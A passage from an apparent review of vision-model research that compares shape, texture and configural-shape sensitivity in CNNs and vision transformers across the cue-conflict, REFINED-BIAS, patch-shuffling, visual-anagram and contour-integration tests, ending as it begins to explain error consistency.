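| EVA02-L | ViT | ImageNet | 54.2 | Heinert and colleagues |
| ViT-Base | ViT | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 39.8 | Vishniakov and colleagues |
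| ViT-Huge, CLIP | ViT | LAION-2B | 58.5 | Vishniakov and colleagues |
| Swin-B | ViT with windowed attention | ImageNet | 32.1 | Heinert and colleagues |
| CAFormer | Hybrid | ImageNet | 41.5 | Heinert and colleagues |
| ConvFormer | Hybrid | ImageNet | 27.7 | Heinert and colleagues |
| MLP-Mixer-Large | Neither | not stated | 38.64 | Morrison and colleagues |

Lu and colleagues give 20% to 40% as the typical range for networks, which now looks too low for the larger ones. Still, every model in the table scores well below people, and the highest score there belongs to a CNN. Vishniakov and colleagues cite 87% for a ViT with 22 billion weights. Scores overlap a good deal between architectures. For example, Heinert and colleagues' RegNetY, a CNN, and their ViT-B/16 score almost the same.

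Small differences between rows from different studies mean very little, because the same architecture can score quite differently across studies. AlexNet scored 42.9% in Geirhos et al., 29.80% in Morrison et al. and 26.4% in Kim et al. Inception-v3, another CNN, scored 28.5% in Heinert et al. and 50.4% in Kim et al. Different sets of trained weights are the most likely cause, though differences in how each group prepared the images could also contribute.

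### Pairs that shared their training

Kim and colleagues compare architectures only within a family, because their CNNs were trained with only random cropping as augmentation, while their transformers were also trained on blended or partly masked images. Within the CNNs, architecture matters. BagNets, which are limited to small patches of the image, score between 5% and 7%, while an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the same images with the same augmentation scores 22%. Receptive field size doesn't fully explain the differences, however. BagNets with 9-pixel and 33-pixel patches score about the same, and AlexNet scores higher than ResNet-50 despite having a much smaller receptive field.

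*How to augment your ViTs?* (2021) is one of the better early comparisons of CNNs and ViTs. It trained ResNet-50 and a small ViT on ImageNet with the same set of augmentations. The ResNet-50 models had a much lower shape bias, so different augmentation can't be the only reason for the gap. But ResNet-50 is an old design, and a modern CNN might score higher.

Vishniakov and colleagues tested this with ConvNeXt. Their label-trained models all learned from ImageNet-21k and then from ImageNet, and some pairs are close in both size and accuracy:

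- ConvNeXt-Tiny scored 28.1% and ViT-Small 35.0%.
- ConvNeXt-Base scored 33.3% and ViT-Base 39.8%.
- ConvNeXt-Huge scored 41.3% and ViT-Large 51.3%.

The ViT leads by seven to ten points each time. Vishniakov and colleagues suggest that convolution's locality makes ConvNeXt favor texture. This is plausible, but each design also had its own training recipe, and the scores can't show how much of the lead is due to that. Further training can change a single architecture's score by more than the ViT's lead. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* reports that a CLIP-trained ViT-L's score fell from 59.8% to 32.1% after fine-tuning on ImageNet.

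CLIP allows a comparison of architectures that learned from the same captions. In Heinert and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's CLIP model with a ResNet-101 scored 24.6%, while the one with an attention-based ViT-B/32 scored 56.4%. Some of that gap may come from the ViT's unusually large patches, which are 32 pixels wide and could make fine texture harder to use. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) found that a ViT-B/32 scored nine points higher than the much larger ViT-L/14, which has 14-pixel patches, when both had trained on the same 80 million images.

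The ViT's advantage disappears when the CNN is a ConvNeXt. After CLIP training on LAION-400M, Vishniakov and colleagues measured a shape bias of 45.9% for ConvNeXt-Base and 46.4% for ViT-Base. Among the larger models, trained on LAION-2B, the CNN led by 56.9% to 53.9% at the Large size and by 67.0% to 58.5% at the Huge size, where it had little more than half as many weights as the ViT. If attention alone made networks favour shape, the ViTs should have kept their lead when both designs learned from captions.

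## Does the cue-conflict test measure reliance on texture?

Treating a shape bias of 22% as evidence that a network recognises objects mainly by their texture assumes that the texture in a cue-conflict image is only texture, that both cues are about equally visible, and that the cue the network follows in these images is also the one it depends on in ordinary photographs. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, 2025) and Kim and colleagues dispute these assumptions, and each group built a different test to replace the original.

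### Problems with the images

Some of the textures contain shapes. Style transfer from a picture full of bottles can copy pieces of their outlines, as well as colours, into the new image. Burgert and colleagues give the example of a boat in the texture of chairs. A network that answers "chair" may have detected part of a chair's outline rather than a surface pattern.

Kim and colleagues tested how well style transfer separates shape from texture. Across object classes, networks' accuracy on the shape cue mainly tracked their accuracy on edge drawings. If the shape cue carried an object's overall outline, it should have tracked their accuracy on silhouettes. Accuracy on the texture cue was also correlated with accuracy on shape-only images, which suggests that the textures contain some shape information.

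Even without stray outlines, style transfer copies a CNN's version of texture, which is the correlations between its feature maps. In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) tested whether those correlations match the textures that people name. They used 5,640 photographs that people had sorted into 47 kinds, such as striped and scaly. For each of 13 CNNs, an algorithm sorted the photographs again by the correlations inside the network. A photograph's new group gave at most about 2.7 of the 5.5 bits of information needed to identify its human label.

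The texture also covers the whole image, including the background, so a CNN that adds up local evidence gets more of it for the texture class than for the shape class. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2025) tested 86 networks on images with the texture only inside the object. These images came from *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (Tartaglini, Vong and Lake, 2022), which argues that a fair comparison between people and machines requires close attention to every aspect of the evaluation. Shape bias, adjusted for accuracy, rose substantially, by about as much as it does when networks are trained on stylised images. Part of the rise may have occurred because a blank background also makes the outline easier to see.

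Many of the images are hard to recognise, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote. When Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both cues in each image, they got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture only 42% of the time. The raters also disagreed more about the textures. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several raters beyond chance and reaches 1 when they always agree, was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. People can hardly favour a texture they can't identify, which may explain some of their 95.9% shape bias.

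Burgert and colleagues also suspect that the response screen may have biased people towards shape when they were unsure, because its category icons were silhouettes. The icons are unlikely to fully explain people's preference for shape, since psychologists had identified shape as people's most important cue decades before this test existed.

### Problems with the score

Shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't show how well a network recognises either cue. Kim and colleagues give the example of a network that gets the shape right on 8% of images and the texture on 2%. Its shape bias is 80%, the same as for a network that scores 80% and 20%, although the second network recognises both cues ten times as often. Shape bias can also rise while shape recognition gets worse, if texture recognition falls by a larger proportion.

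The test also discards most of a network's possible answers. If a network's top answer is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", the test records "cat", because rabbits aren't among the 16 categories, even though the network's first answer was wrong. Averaged over Kim and colleagues' CNNs, this restriction raised the share of images classified by shape from 4% to 20%, and by texture from 21% to 30%. But it doesn't always change the ratio of shape to texture answers much. ResNet-50's shape bias was 22% with the restriction and just under 20% without it.

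### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues distinguish preferring a cue from relying on it. A network may classify a cue-conflict image by its texture because the texture is more conspicuous, yet rely on shape in ordinary photographs. To measure reliance, they weakened one cue at a time and recorded how much accuracy fell.

They disrupted shape by cutting each photograph into squares and shuffling them. A 3 × 3 grid, with squares about 75 pixels wide, disturbs the overall layout (global shape). A 6 × 6 grid, with squares about 37 pixels wide, also breaks up local shape. They weakened texture with a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with neighbours of similar colour, smoothing surfaces while mostly keeping edges. They removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale.

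Twenty people saw 800 photographs from 16 categories, each for 200 milliseconds and in only one version. They chose a category from an alphabetical grid of names or clicked "not clear". A network's answer counted as correct only if the correct category had a probability above 0.5. The table shows relative accuracy (accuracy on the altered photographs divided by accuracy on the originals). ConvMixer is a CNN that starts by cutting the image into patches, as a ViT does.

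| Observer | Weights (millions) | Training images | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 0.965 | 0.763 | 0.979 |
| ResNet-50, basic recipe | 26 | ImageNet | 0.832 | 0.276 | 0.795 |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 26 | ImageNet | 0.943 | 0.618 | 0.867 |
| ConvNeXt | 29 | ImageNet | 0.938 | 0.606 | 0.910 |
| EfficientNet | 30 | 300 million, then ImageNet | 0.870 | 0.240 | 0.892 |
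| ConvMixer | 21 | ImageNet | 0.920 | 0.437 | 0.815 |
| ViT | 87 | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 0.930 | 0.636 | 0.921 |
| DeiT | 87 | ImageNet | 0.938 | 0.730 | 0.926 |
| Swin | 88 | ImageNet | 0.924 | 0.713 | 0.906 |
| CLIP ViT | 87 | 400 million, with captions | 0.959 | 0.758 | 0.949 |

The basic ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when the filter smoothed the textures, but only 28% when shuffling broke up local shape. A network that relied on texture alone should have shown the opposite pattern. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mostly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture.

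But the two alterations are not equally strong. Burgert and colleagues found that the filter left about 52% of the texture signal in a photograph, while 6 × 6 shuffling left about 18% of the shape signal. Comparing 0.795 with 0.276 therefore can't show which cue matters more to the network. Shuffling also adds artificial edges where the squares meet. To measure the effect of those edges alone, Burgert and colleagues drew them onto unshuffled photographs. With an 8 × 8 grid, the edges alone cut the basic ResNet-50's score to 0.54, and full shuffling cut it to 0.07. For ConvNeXtV2, a later version of ConvNeXt, the figures were 0.91 and 0.35. So some of the ResNet-50's apparent reliance on local shape is sensitivity to the added edges, though shuffling clearly does further damage.

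Comparing networks under the same alteration is safer. The modern training recipe, with 600 passes through the data and heavy augmentation, raised ResNet-50 from 0.276 to 0.618 with no change in architecture. The ViT scored only 0.018 higher, despite its larger training set. DeiT and Swin still score about 0.1 higher than the modern ResNet and ConvNeXt after training on ImageNet alone, but they have roughly three times as many weights.

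A modern training recipe is not always enough, either. EfficientNet scored 0.240 despite learning from 300 million extra images, and ConvMixer scored 0.437 despite augmentation that blends images and erases parts of them. Burgert and colleagues suggest from these results that architecture or limited capacity may still matter. They also warn that some augmentations resemble patch shuffling, so the modern networks may simply have been trained on something like the test.

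CLIP's score of 0.758 is close to the human 0.763. Burgert and colleagues credit its training on captions, but its 400 million training images could also be responsible. The 0.5 threshold also makes the exact distance from people uncertain. When they counted a network's top answer regardless of its probability, ConvNeXtV2 rose from 0.647 to 0.748 under local-shape disruption, nearly matching people. They report this check for three CNNs but not for CLIP.

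Burgert and colleagues also kept the architecture fixed and changed the subject matter, training ResNet-50s on medical and satellite images with the same simple augmentation. Smoothing textures hurt the satellite networks far more than the networks for everyday photographs, and removing colour did the most damage in most of the medical datasets. These differences are strong evidence against a fixed preference built into convolution. Many kinds of land, such as fields and residential areas, are easier to identify by surface pattern than by outline, and a CNN trained to label them learns to use the pattern.

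### Showing one cue at a time

Kim and colleagues' replacement, REFINED-BIAS, removes the conflict by using images that each contain either a shape or a texture. It uses ten classes with distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses, and ten with distinctive textures, such as strawberries and cheetahs, with 300 images for each. The shape images show an object's contours in white on black. For the texture images, Kim and colleagues cut patches from inside the object and rearranged them, which leaves out its outline.

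Scoring uses the full list of labels. If r is the rank of the correct label among all of a network's answers, the two sensitivities over N images are:

Shape-Sens = (1/N) Σ 1/r_shape

Texture-Sens = (1/N) Σ 1/r_texture

A correct label earns 1 if the model ranks it first, 1/2 if second and 1/100 if hundredth. The shape and texture scores are reported separately, and dividing Shape-Sens by their sum gives a shape preference comparable to the old score.

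Sixty-six people rated the new images and 22 rated the old ones. Those who rated the new images identified 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures, and their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture. The new images are clearly more legible, although some of the improvement must come from choosing classes that are easy to tell apart.

Kim and colleagues checked whether the new test responds sensibly to training by comparing a basic ResNet-50 with 31 others trained in different ways. They predicted the effect of each training strategy beforehand. For instance, they expected adversarial training, which uses images with tiny alterations designed to fool the network, to favour neither cue.

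| Strategy (number of models) | Expected shift | Cue-conflict test | REFINED-BIAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape augmentation (3) | Shape | None (p = 0.18) | Shape (p = 0.018) |
| Contrastive learning (3) | Shape | None (p = 0.68) | Shape (p = 0.009) |
| Texture distortion (5) | Shape | Shape (p = 0.003) | Shape (p = 0.010) |
| Mixed augmentation (8) | Shape | Texture (p < 0.001) | Shape (p = 0.002) |
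| Adversarial training (12) | Neither | Shape (p < 0.001) | Neither (p = 0.49) |

Adversarial training shows how misleading the old ratio can be. One model with heavy adversarial training had a shape bias of 74% on the cue-conflict images, against 22% for the basic ResNet-50. But on REFINED-BIAS it was less sensitive than the basic network to both shape (0.43 against 0.56) and texture (0.50 against 0.57), so it had evidently not become better at recognising shapes.

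The new preference score should be interpreted with the same caution. Two of the three contrastive models gained little shape sensitivity, and their preference shifted toward shape mainly because their texture sensitivity dropped. Mixed augmentation, which blends images or masks parts of them, raised sensitivity to both shape and texture.

Matching the predictions is good validation only if the predictions are right, and it isn't obvious that adversarial training should leave the balance between shape and texture unchanged. The results also depend on the choice of classes. When Kim and colleagues used classes without a distinctive shape or texture, none of the four expected shifts towards shape was statistically significant. The proposed replacements also disagree with one another. Kim and colleagues ran the same comparison with Burgert and colleagues' method and with Tartaglini, Vong and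 Lake's images, and neither reproduced the expected pattern.

Kim and colleagues also argue that the cue-conflict test gives contradictory results about ImageNet accuracy. When only the training varies, networks with a stronger texture preference are more accurate, but when only the architecture varies, networks with a stronger shape preference are more accurate. On REFINED-BIAS, shape preference goes with higher accuracy in both comparisons. The opposite correlations on the cue-conflict test are not strictly inconsistent, since changing the training and changing the architecture are different interventions. But they do mean that the cue-conflict score alone is not enough to conclude that more shape bias makes a better classifier.

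REFINED-BIAS also links architecture to shape and texture sensitivity more clearly than the old test did. Among 14 CNNs trained with the same basic augmentation, those with larger receptive fields tended to be more sensitive to shape (a rank correlation of 0.94), and those with smaller ones tended to be more sensitive to texture (0.91). For example, BagNet-33 scored 0.24 for shape and 0.80 for texture, while ResNet-152 scored 0.64 and 0.52. Kim and colleagues note that these correlations don't prove receptive field size is the cause. CNNs with large receptive fields also tend to be deeper.

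The comparison with transformers is less flattering to attention. Two plain ViTs had shape sensitivities of 0.75 and 0.72, well above the basic ResNet-50, but their training had included mixed augmentation. The ResNet-50s that also had mixed augmentation scored between about 0.74 and 0.85. These recipes were not identical, so the figures don't show that the CNN is better, but they give no support to the idea that attention is needed for high shape sensitivity. (Swin and CMT, which add more local processing to a transformer, did score higher than the plain ViTs.)

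### Whether networks perceive texture as people do

A network could favour texture and still represent textures differently from people. The cue-conflict test can't detect this, because it records only whether the network's answer matched the shape or the texture. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (De Paolis, Baroni and colleagues, 2026) compared the representations more directly, using photographs of textures and three kinds of artificial version, from coarse black-and-white patterns to close imitations. The 51 participants each saw three images per trial for 200 milliseconds, two of one kind and one of another, and picked the odd one out.

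For each network, de Paolis and colleagues measured how well the similarities among textures of one kind predicted those among matching textures of another kind. They then correlated these values with people's accuracy at telling the kinds apart. The correlations were 0.94 to 0.96 for three ViTs (CLIP, DINO-v2 and iGPT) and a statistically non-significant 0.66 for the one CNN, VGG-19.

That is a large difference, but each correlation rests on only six pairs of texture kinds. The only CNN tested, VGG-19, dates from 2014 and can't represent all CNNs. De Paolis and colleagues partly concede this, although they expect other CNNs to behave like it. They attribute the result to architecture because the three ViTs share attention but were trained with different objectives. However, none of the three was trained to predict labels, as VGG-19 was, and at least one, CLIP, learned from different images.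 The result is a good reason to test a ViT and a modern CNN with the same training, but until someone does, it is only weak evidence about the effect of attention itself.

### The case for the original test

Geirhos and colleagues anticipated some of the objections by defining texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout. They allowed it to contain small shapes, so a crowd of bottles counts as a texture. On that definition, the test sets the shape of one object against many repeated local pieces. The complaint about impure textures is therefore partly a disagreement about what "texture" means, though it still matters for anyone who uses the word to mean surface pattern.

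They also used only source pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly. Those networks could therefore recognise each object and texture before style transfer combined them, which partly addresses the concern about low sensitivity.

Style transfer was itself meant to avoid CNNs' poor performance on unfamiliar kinds of image. REFINED-BIAS reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The CNNs it tested ranked the correct answer first for 46% of the contour images and 63% of the texture images, and the contour images, which are white lines on black, still look very different from photographs.

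Shape bias on the cue-conflict test rises when training makes texture useless. Geirhos and colleagues built Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which the style of a random painting replaces each photograph's texture. A ResNet-50 trained on it had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for one trained on ordinary ImageNet, even though the test images were made with a different style-transfer algorithm. A BagNet limited to 9-pixel patches had a top-five accuracy of 10% on the stylised pictures and 70% on the ordinary ones, so stylisation had removed most of the usable local evidence. Yet when Doshi and colleagues mapped which parts of an image influenced a ResNet-50 trained on stylised images, they often found small, texture-rich fragments rather than the full object. They call shape bias useful but incomplete, and found that it predicted robustness to noise less well than their own Configural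 Shape Score.

Only a cue-conflict test shows which cue a network follows when shape and texture point to different classes. Weakening a cue shows how much the network depends on it, and isolating a cue shows whether the network can use it.

### Conclusions that hold on every measure

Older CNNs with basic training depend more than people do on small-scale detail. Cue-conflict images, patch shuffling, and Baker and colleagues' experiments with altered contours all show a large gap. The claim that this detail is "texture" is much harder to defend. The same ResNet-50 design strongly favours texture on cue-conflict images, but it is almost equally sensitive to shape and texture on REFINED-BIAS and still recognises most photographs after smoothing. "Local features" is a safer description because it covers both surface patterns and short pieces of contour.

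Changing only the training can dramatically change ResNet-50's results on all three tests, and the results on satellite images show that the cue a CNN needs can depend on the subject matter. Architecture still has an effect, most clearly in extreme cases such as BagNets, which use small patches and have very low shape scores on both the cue-conflict test and REFINED-BIAS.

The evidence does not support the belief that ViTs are inherently more shape-based than CNNs. A plain ViT and a well-trained ResNet-50 perform similarly in Burgert and colleagues' test, and on REFINED-BIAS the ViT has no clear advantage over ResNets trained with similar augmentation. ViTs may still have a smaller advantage, given DeiT's and Swin's results and label-trained ViTs' lead of seven to ten points over ConvNeXt on the cue-conflict test.

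These tests are less informative about whether a network uses the arrangement of an object's parts. When Burgert and colleagues cut photographs into nine squares and shuffled them, people kept 96.5% of their accuracy, because a single square often contained enough to identify the object. Testing for arrangement requires images in which the object can't be identified from its parts alone.

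## Recognising objects by the arrangement of their parts

A network can have a high shape bias without using configural shape, the arrangement of an object's parts, because a single part can be enough for it to classify the object by shape.

In *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception* (2022), Baker and Elder used animal silhouettes to test whether people and CNNs are sensitive to configural shape. They cut each silhouette along a horizontal line, mirrored the bottom half and rejoined the halves. An altered bear still has a bear's head and paws, but its legs face the wrong way. People recognised the altered animals less well than the intact ones, while the CNNs did about as well on both.

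The manipulation has some weaknesses. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, the paper that introduced the Configural Shape Score, points out that mirroring half of a symmetric shape changes nothing, and that a black silhouette can hide subtle differences in configuration. CNNs are also not very good at recognising silhouettes. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* cites an accuracy of about 40%, which leaves less room for a drop. A network that does equally well on a Frankenstein evidently didn't need the arrangement for that image, but it might still be able to use arrangement when the parts alone are not enough.

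In *Configural-Shape Representation in Deep Neural Networks*, Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2024) compared a network's internal response to a photograph with its response to altered copies. Shifting, rotating or resizing an object preserves its configuration, while shuffling squares of the image destroys it. Their index is a network's average tolerance of the first three changes minus its tolerance of shuffling, with a maximum of 1. Training on stylised images, which greatly raises ResNet-50's shape bias, only raised its index from 0.242 to 0.250. The index doesn't measure configuration alone, since networks also lost points for tolerating rotation poorly. Still, a network that had come to depend on whole shapes would very likely have gained more than 0.01.

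### Two animals from the same sixteen pieces

In the visual anagrams test, a model can't tell paired images apart by their parts alone. Each anagram is a pair of images made from the same 16 square pieces, which form, for example, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

Doshi, Fel and colleagues made the pairs with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes a little at each step, guided by a text description. At every step, the model predicts the noise twice, once for the canvas as it stands and once with the pieces rearranged. The researchers put the second prediction back in the original order and combined it with the first, so the pieces gradually came to suit both animals. The descriptions specified simple black paint on a grey background so that colour and fur would not reveal the animal.

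There are nine kinds of animal and 72 pairs. A pair counts only if the network names both animals correctly. For N pairs of images x₁ and x₂ with correct labels y₁ and y₂, the Configural Shape Score is:

CSS = (1/N) Σ 1[f(x₁) = y₁ and f(x₂) = y₂]

Here f(x) is the network's answer, and the bracket equals 1 if both answers are right and 0 otherwise. Random guessing scores 1/81, or about 1.2%. A network whose answers did not depend at all on the arrangement would score 0, because it would give both images the same answer.

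People saw each image for 750 milliseconds, nearly four times as long as in the cue-conflict experiment, so they had more time to look around it. A noise pattern followed each image, and people chose from nine icons. Doshi and colleagues plot the human score without giving a number, call it an approximate baseline, and report that the best networks come close to it.

### What separates high scores from low ones

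The 86 networks' configural sensitivity ranged from almost none to nearly human. The table shows scores for some of them, including those at the extremes, as percentages and numbers of pairs. SigLIP and EVA-CLIP, like CLIP, are trained on images and captions. DINOv2 is self-supervised.

| Model | Design | Training | CSS (%) | Pairs correct (of 72) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | CNN limited to small patches | Labels | 5.5 | 4 |
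| ResNet-50 | CNN | Labels | 16.67 | 12 |
| ViT-B/16 | ViT | Labels | 23.61 | 17 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | ViT | Self-supervised | 61.11 | 44 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | ViT | Captions | 77.78 | 56 |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | ViT | Captions | 77.78 | 56 |

The most useful comparison is between the two ViT-B/16 models, which share a backbone and have similar ImageNet accuracy (76.35% for the model trained with labels and 74.96% for SigLIP). SigLIP solves more than three times as many anagrams, so self-attention alone is not enough for a high score. The training objective may not explain the whole difference, because SigLIP also learned from different images.

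Those images may matter more than usual here because the anagrams look like paintings, which are probably more common among captioned web pictures than in ImageNet. Suppose a network performs poorly on this style and classifies only 49% of single images correctly. If its errors on the two images of a pair were independent, it would get both right 24% of the time, which is the supervised ViT's score, even if it had no particular trouble with the arrangement of parts. Doshi and colleagues reply that even low-scoring networks can classify single anagram images successfully.

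Their comparison of internal representations is more convincing. They measured how similarly a network represents two images that show different animals made of the same pieces, and two that show the same animal made of different pieces. In ResNet-50, shared pieces mattered more than a shared animal at every layer. EVA-CLIP's early layers showed the same pattern, but the animal began to matter just past the midpoint, and by the last layers shared pieces made no difference. Across all the networks, the influence of the animal category on the final layer correlated strongly with CSS (r = 0.80). An unfamiliar painting style wouldn't easily explain why ResNet-50 keeps grouping images by their pieces.

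CSS has a correlation of 0.64 with shape bias (in a version adjusted for accuracy), so each accounts for only about 41% of the variance in the other. Training on stylised images, adversarial training, and keeping only the strongest responses in each layer (top-k sparsity) all raise shape bias a good deal but had little or no effect on CSS. One would expect this if these methods make networks rely less on surface patterns but leave short pieces of contour as useful as before.

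Rearranging the pieces of an anagram creates new junctions between them, and a network might recognise the wolf from a few of these seams without combining anything over a longer distance. BagNets are a good control because their patches can straddle a seam but can't cover much more. With patches of 9, 17 and 33 pixels, they solved two, one and four of the 72 pairs respectively, despite ImageNet accuracies of 41% to 61%. This rules out very local seam cues. However, the pieces are 64 pixels wide, so a network that combined just two or three neighbouring pieces would use information from a much larger area than a BagNet can, but still wouldn't need the whole animal.

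The test used only 72 pairs, but when Doshi and colleagues repeated it with 1,440, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.99.

### Blocking attention between distant patches

In a ViT, patches can exchange information only through attention, so disabling some of the attention shows what the network used it for. Doshi and colleagues did this to DINOv2-B/14, which divides an image into a 16 × 16 grid of patches, each 14 pixels wide. They changed the attention in one transformer block at a time, without retraining the network.

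In one condition, each patch could receive information only from patches within a radius of one or two steps, counted horizontally and vertically. A radius of two covers at most 13 of the 256 patches, in an area 70 pixels across, slightly wider than one piece of the anagram. In the other condition, each patch could receive information only from patches outside the radius. The class token, an extra token that collects information for the final decision, could always receive information from the entire image.

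Restricting each patch's attention to its near neighbours substantially changed the class token and sharply lowered the CSS, mainly when applied to a middle block rather than an early or late one. Blocking attention to near neighbours had little or no effect. The supervised ViT-B/16 depended less on long-range attention, although its architecture allows just as much.

The first condition removes at least 243 patches from a patch's view and the second removes at most 13, so some of the difference in their effects may come from how much information was lost rather than how far away it was. A control that removed 243 patches at random would have helped separate these explanations. But each condition removed the same amount in every block, so the amount can't explain why the middle blocks were so much more vulnerable.

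Disabling long-range attention in one block of a large network might have too small an effect to notice, so Doshi and colleagues also disabled it in every block before or after a chosen point, in four sizes of DINOv2. The largest losses again came from the middle blocks, and the remaining blocks couldn't make up for them.

Long-range attention also has to preserve where things are. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) separates positional information from content in a ViT's activations. DINOv2 maintains an explicit spatial layout while the content changes gradually from layer to layer. In a supervised ViT, position has less influence and the content changes less. *When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes the same combination in high-scoring networks generally, with the layout staying intact into the deeper layers while long-range interactions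 enrich what each patch represents.

This suggests that a better way of encoding position might help even without a new objective, and it seems to. Relative encodings replace a standard ViT's absolute positions with the offsets between patches, which describe arrangement more directly. Supervised ViT-B/16 models scored 38.89% with relative embeddings and 51.38% with rotary embeddings (RoPE), a popular relative scheme, compared with 23.61% for the standard model. This is the study's best evidence that architecture matters within the ViT family, though the paper doesn't say whether the variants shared a training recipe.

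### Can a well-trained CNN do it?

The 86 networks include several CNNs with strong training: ResNets with heavy augmentation, a ResNet-50 pretrained on a billion Instagram images, ConvNeXt and ConvNeXtV2. None of them is in the top group, which consists entirely of ViTs (DINOv2, SigLIP and EVA-CLIP models). *When Models See Wholes* reports that supervised CNNs and supervised ViTs both fail, even when they are as accurate as the high scorers.

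But the study tested no CNN with the kind of training that worked for the ViTs. Its caption-trained networks and DINOv2 models are all ViTs. The closest CNN, ConvNeXtV2, first learned to fill in hidden parts of images and was then fine-tuned on ImageNet labels, and the fine-tuning may have done some harm.

*From Local Cues to Global Percepts* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tests sensitivity to the arrangement of parts with an odd-one-out task. Each trial shows a photograph and two synthetic versions that preserve its local patterns but scramble its layout, and the network or person has to pick the odd one out. Most label-trained networks did worse than the 32 human participants, and the ViTs were not reliably better than the CNNs. Self-supervised and CLIP-trained models did much better, in some cases better than people, but fine-tuning them on classification substantially reduced this sensitivity.

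They also found that a ConvNeXt trained to fill in hidden parts of images separates objects from their backgrounds in its activations, much as a ViT with the same kind of training does. So convolution doesn't prevent a network from learning at least some global organisation.

This might not carry over to anagrams. Separating an object from its background is easier than identifying it by the arrangement of its parts. In the odd-one-out test, the right answer is also the only real photograph of the three, so a network could pick it by detecting artefacts in the other two. The two tests sometimes disagree. Li, Wen and colleagues report that top-k sparsity restores sensitivity to global structure after fine-tuning, but it had no effect on CSS. No CNN is known to match the best ViTs on anagrams, but the obvious candidate, a ConvNeXt trained on captions, wasn't tested.

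### Joining up broken contours

A network may have to work out which bits of contour belong together before it can use the arrangement of an object's parts. Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* with 50 people and 1,038 models from 13 architecture families, including CNNs, ViTs and hybrids. They reduced pictures of everyday objects to fragments scattered along the contours, at nine levels from 12% to 100% of the maximum number of fragments. Half the participants saw short line segments that followed the contour, and half saw dots, which have no direction. Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds, then chose from 12 categories.

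People were still right about half the time with only 35% of the fragments. Most models were barely above the chance level of 8%. With every fragment present, the study's fitted curves give an accuracy of about 82% for people and 15% for models using their ordinary ImageNet labels. Fitting a new linear classifier to each model's features, using 120 fragmented images, raised the models' accuracy to about 44%. The final readout therefore accounted for some of the gap between models and people, but most of the gap remained.

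The size of the training dataset strongly predicted performance (r = 0.814), and models began to approach human performance only when trained on about five billion images. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, came close to human performance without any extra fitting. Both people and models did better with line segments than with dots, and this advantage was larger in models trained on more data, which suggests that they were learning to use the direction of the fragments to join them up, as people do.

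Lonnqvist and colleagues found architecture relatively unimportant compared with dataset size and compute. However, they averaged the effects of the architecture families, which could hide a substantial advantage for one of them. Most of the models were also trained by other groups, so data and architecture didn't vary independently. Even so, a correlation of 0.8 with dataset size across such varied models suggests that architecture matters much less than one would expect from the cue-conflict literature.

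They also ran an experiment, which is better evidence than the correlation. They trained ResNet-18, a small CNN, on ImageNet together with fragmented copies of its images. It got better at recognising fragmented objects and slightly worse on colour pictures, and its shape bias rose above that of a ResNet-50 trained on stylised images. So a small CNN can learn some of this from 1.3 million photographs if the training requires it. However, a model could join contours without using the arrangement of parts, and a high shape bias doesn't show that it uses the arrangement either.

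### What training has to add

To solve anagrams, a network must be able to pass information between distant parts of the image. BagNets can't do this and fail, and DINOv2 fails when its middle blocks can no longer do it. An ordinary ResNet can also pass information between distant parts, though less directly than a network with attention. The results for relative position encodings suggest that design details affect how well a network uses this ability.

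Label prediction gives a network little reason to use the arrangement of parts, because small patches are enough to classify most ImageNet photographs. Doshi and colleagues argue that the successful training objectives reward consistency between the parts and the whole. DINOv2 trains a student network, given small crops of a photograph, to match the output of a teacher network given larger ones, so the student has to infer the whole from a part. Captions may have a similar effect because they describe the entire picture. Doshi and colleagues consider filling in missing pixels insufficient on its own, because nearby pixels are often enough to predict them. Li, Wen and colleagues are more optimistic about pixel filling, but they measured something easier.

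The explanation is plausible, and it fits the large gap between two ViTs with the same backbone. It would be better supported if someone had trained a ViT and a modern CNN on the same images, each once with labels and once with DINOv2's objective, and tested all four networks on the anagrams.

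## Error consistency: do models and people fail on the same images?

Cue-conflict images and visual anagrams each test for a feature that researchers chose in advance. Error consistency is more general because it uses only the mistakes that two observers make on the same images. A network that relies on the same features as people should have trouble with the same images, even if nobody knows what those features are.

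### From overlap to κ

Suppose two observers classify the same set of images. Each answer counts only as right or wrong, so calling a dog a cat is no better than calling it a truck. The observed overlap, c_obs, is the share of images that both observers get right or both get wrong.

Some overlap occurs by chance. If the observers have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right on a share p₁p₂ of the images and both be wrong on a share (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). The expected overlap is the sum:

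c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

The difference c_obs − c_exp is the overlap beyond chance. It can't exceed 1 − c_exp, the value it takes when the observers agree on every image. Dividing the difference by this limit gives κ, a statistic that Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960 and that Geirhos and colleagues applied to people and networks in *Beyond accuracy*:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

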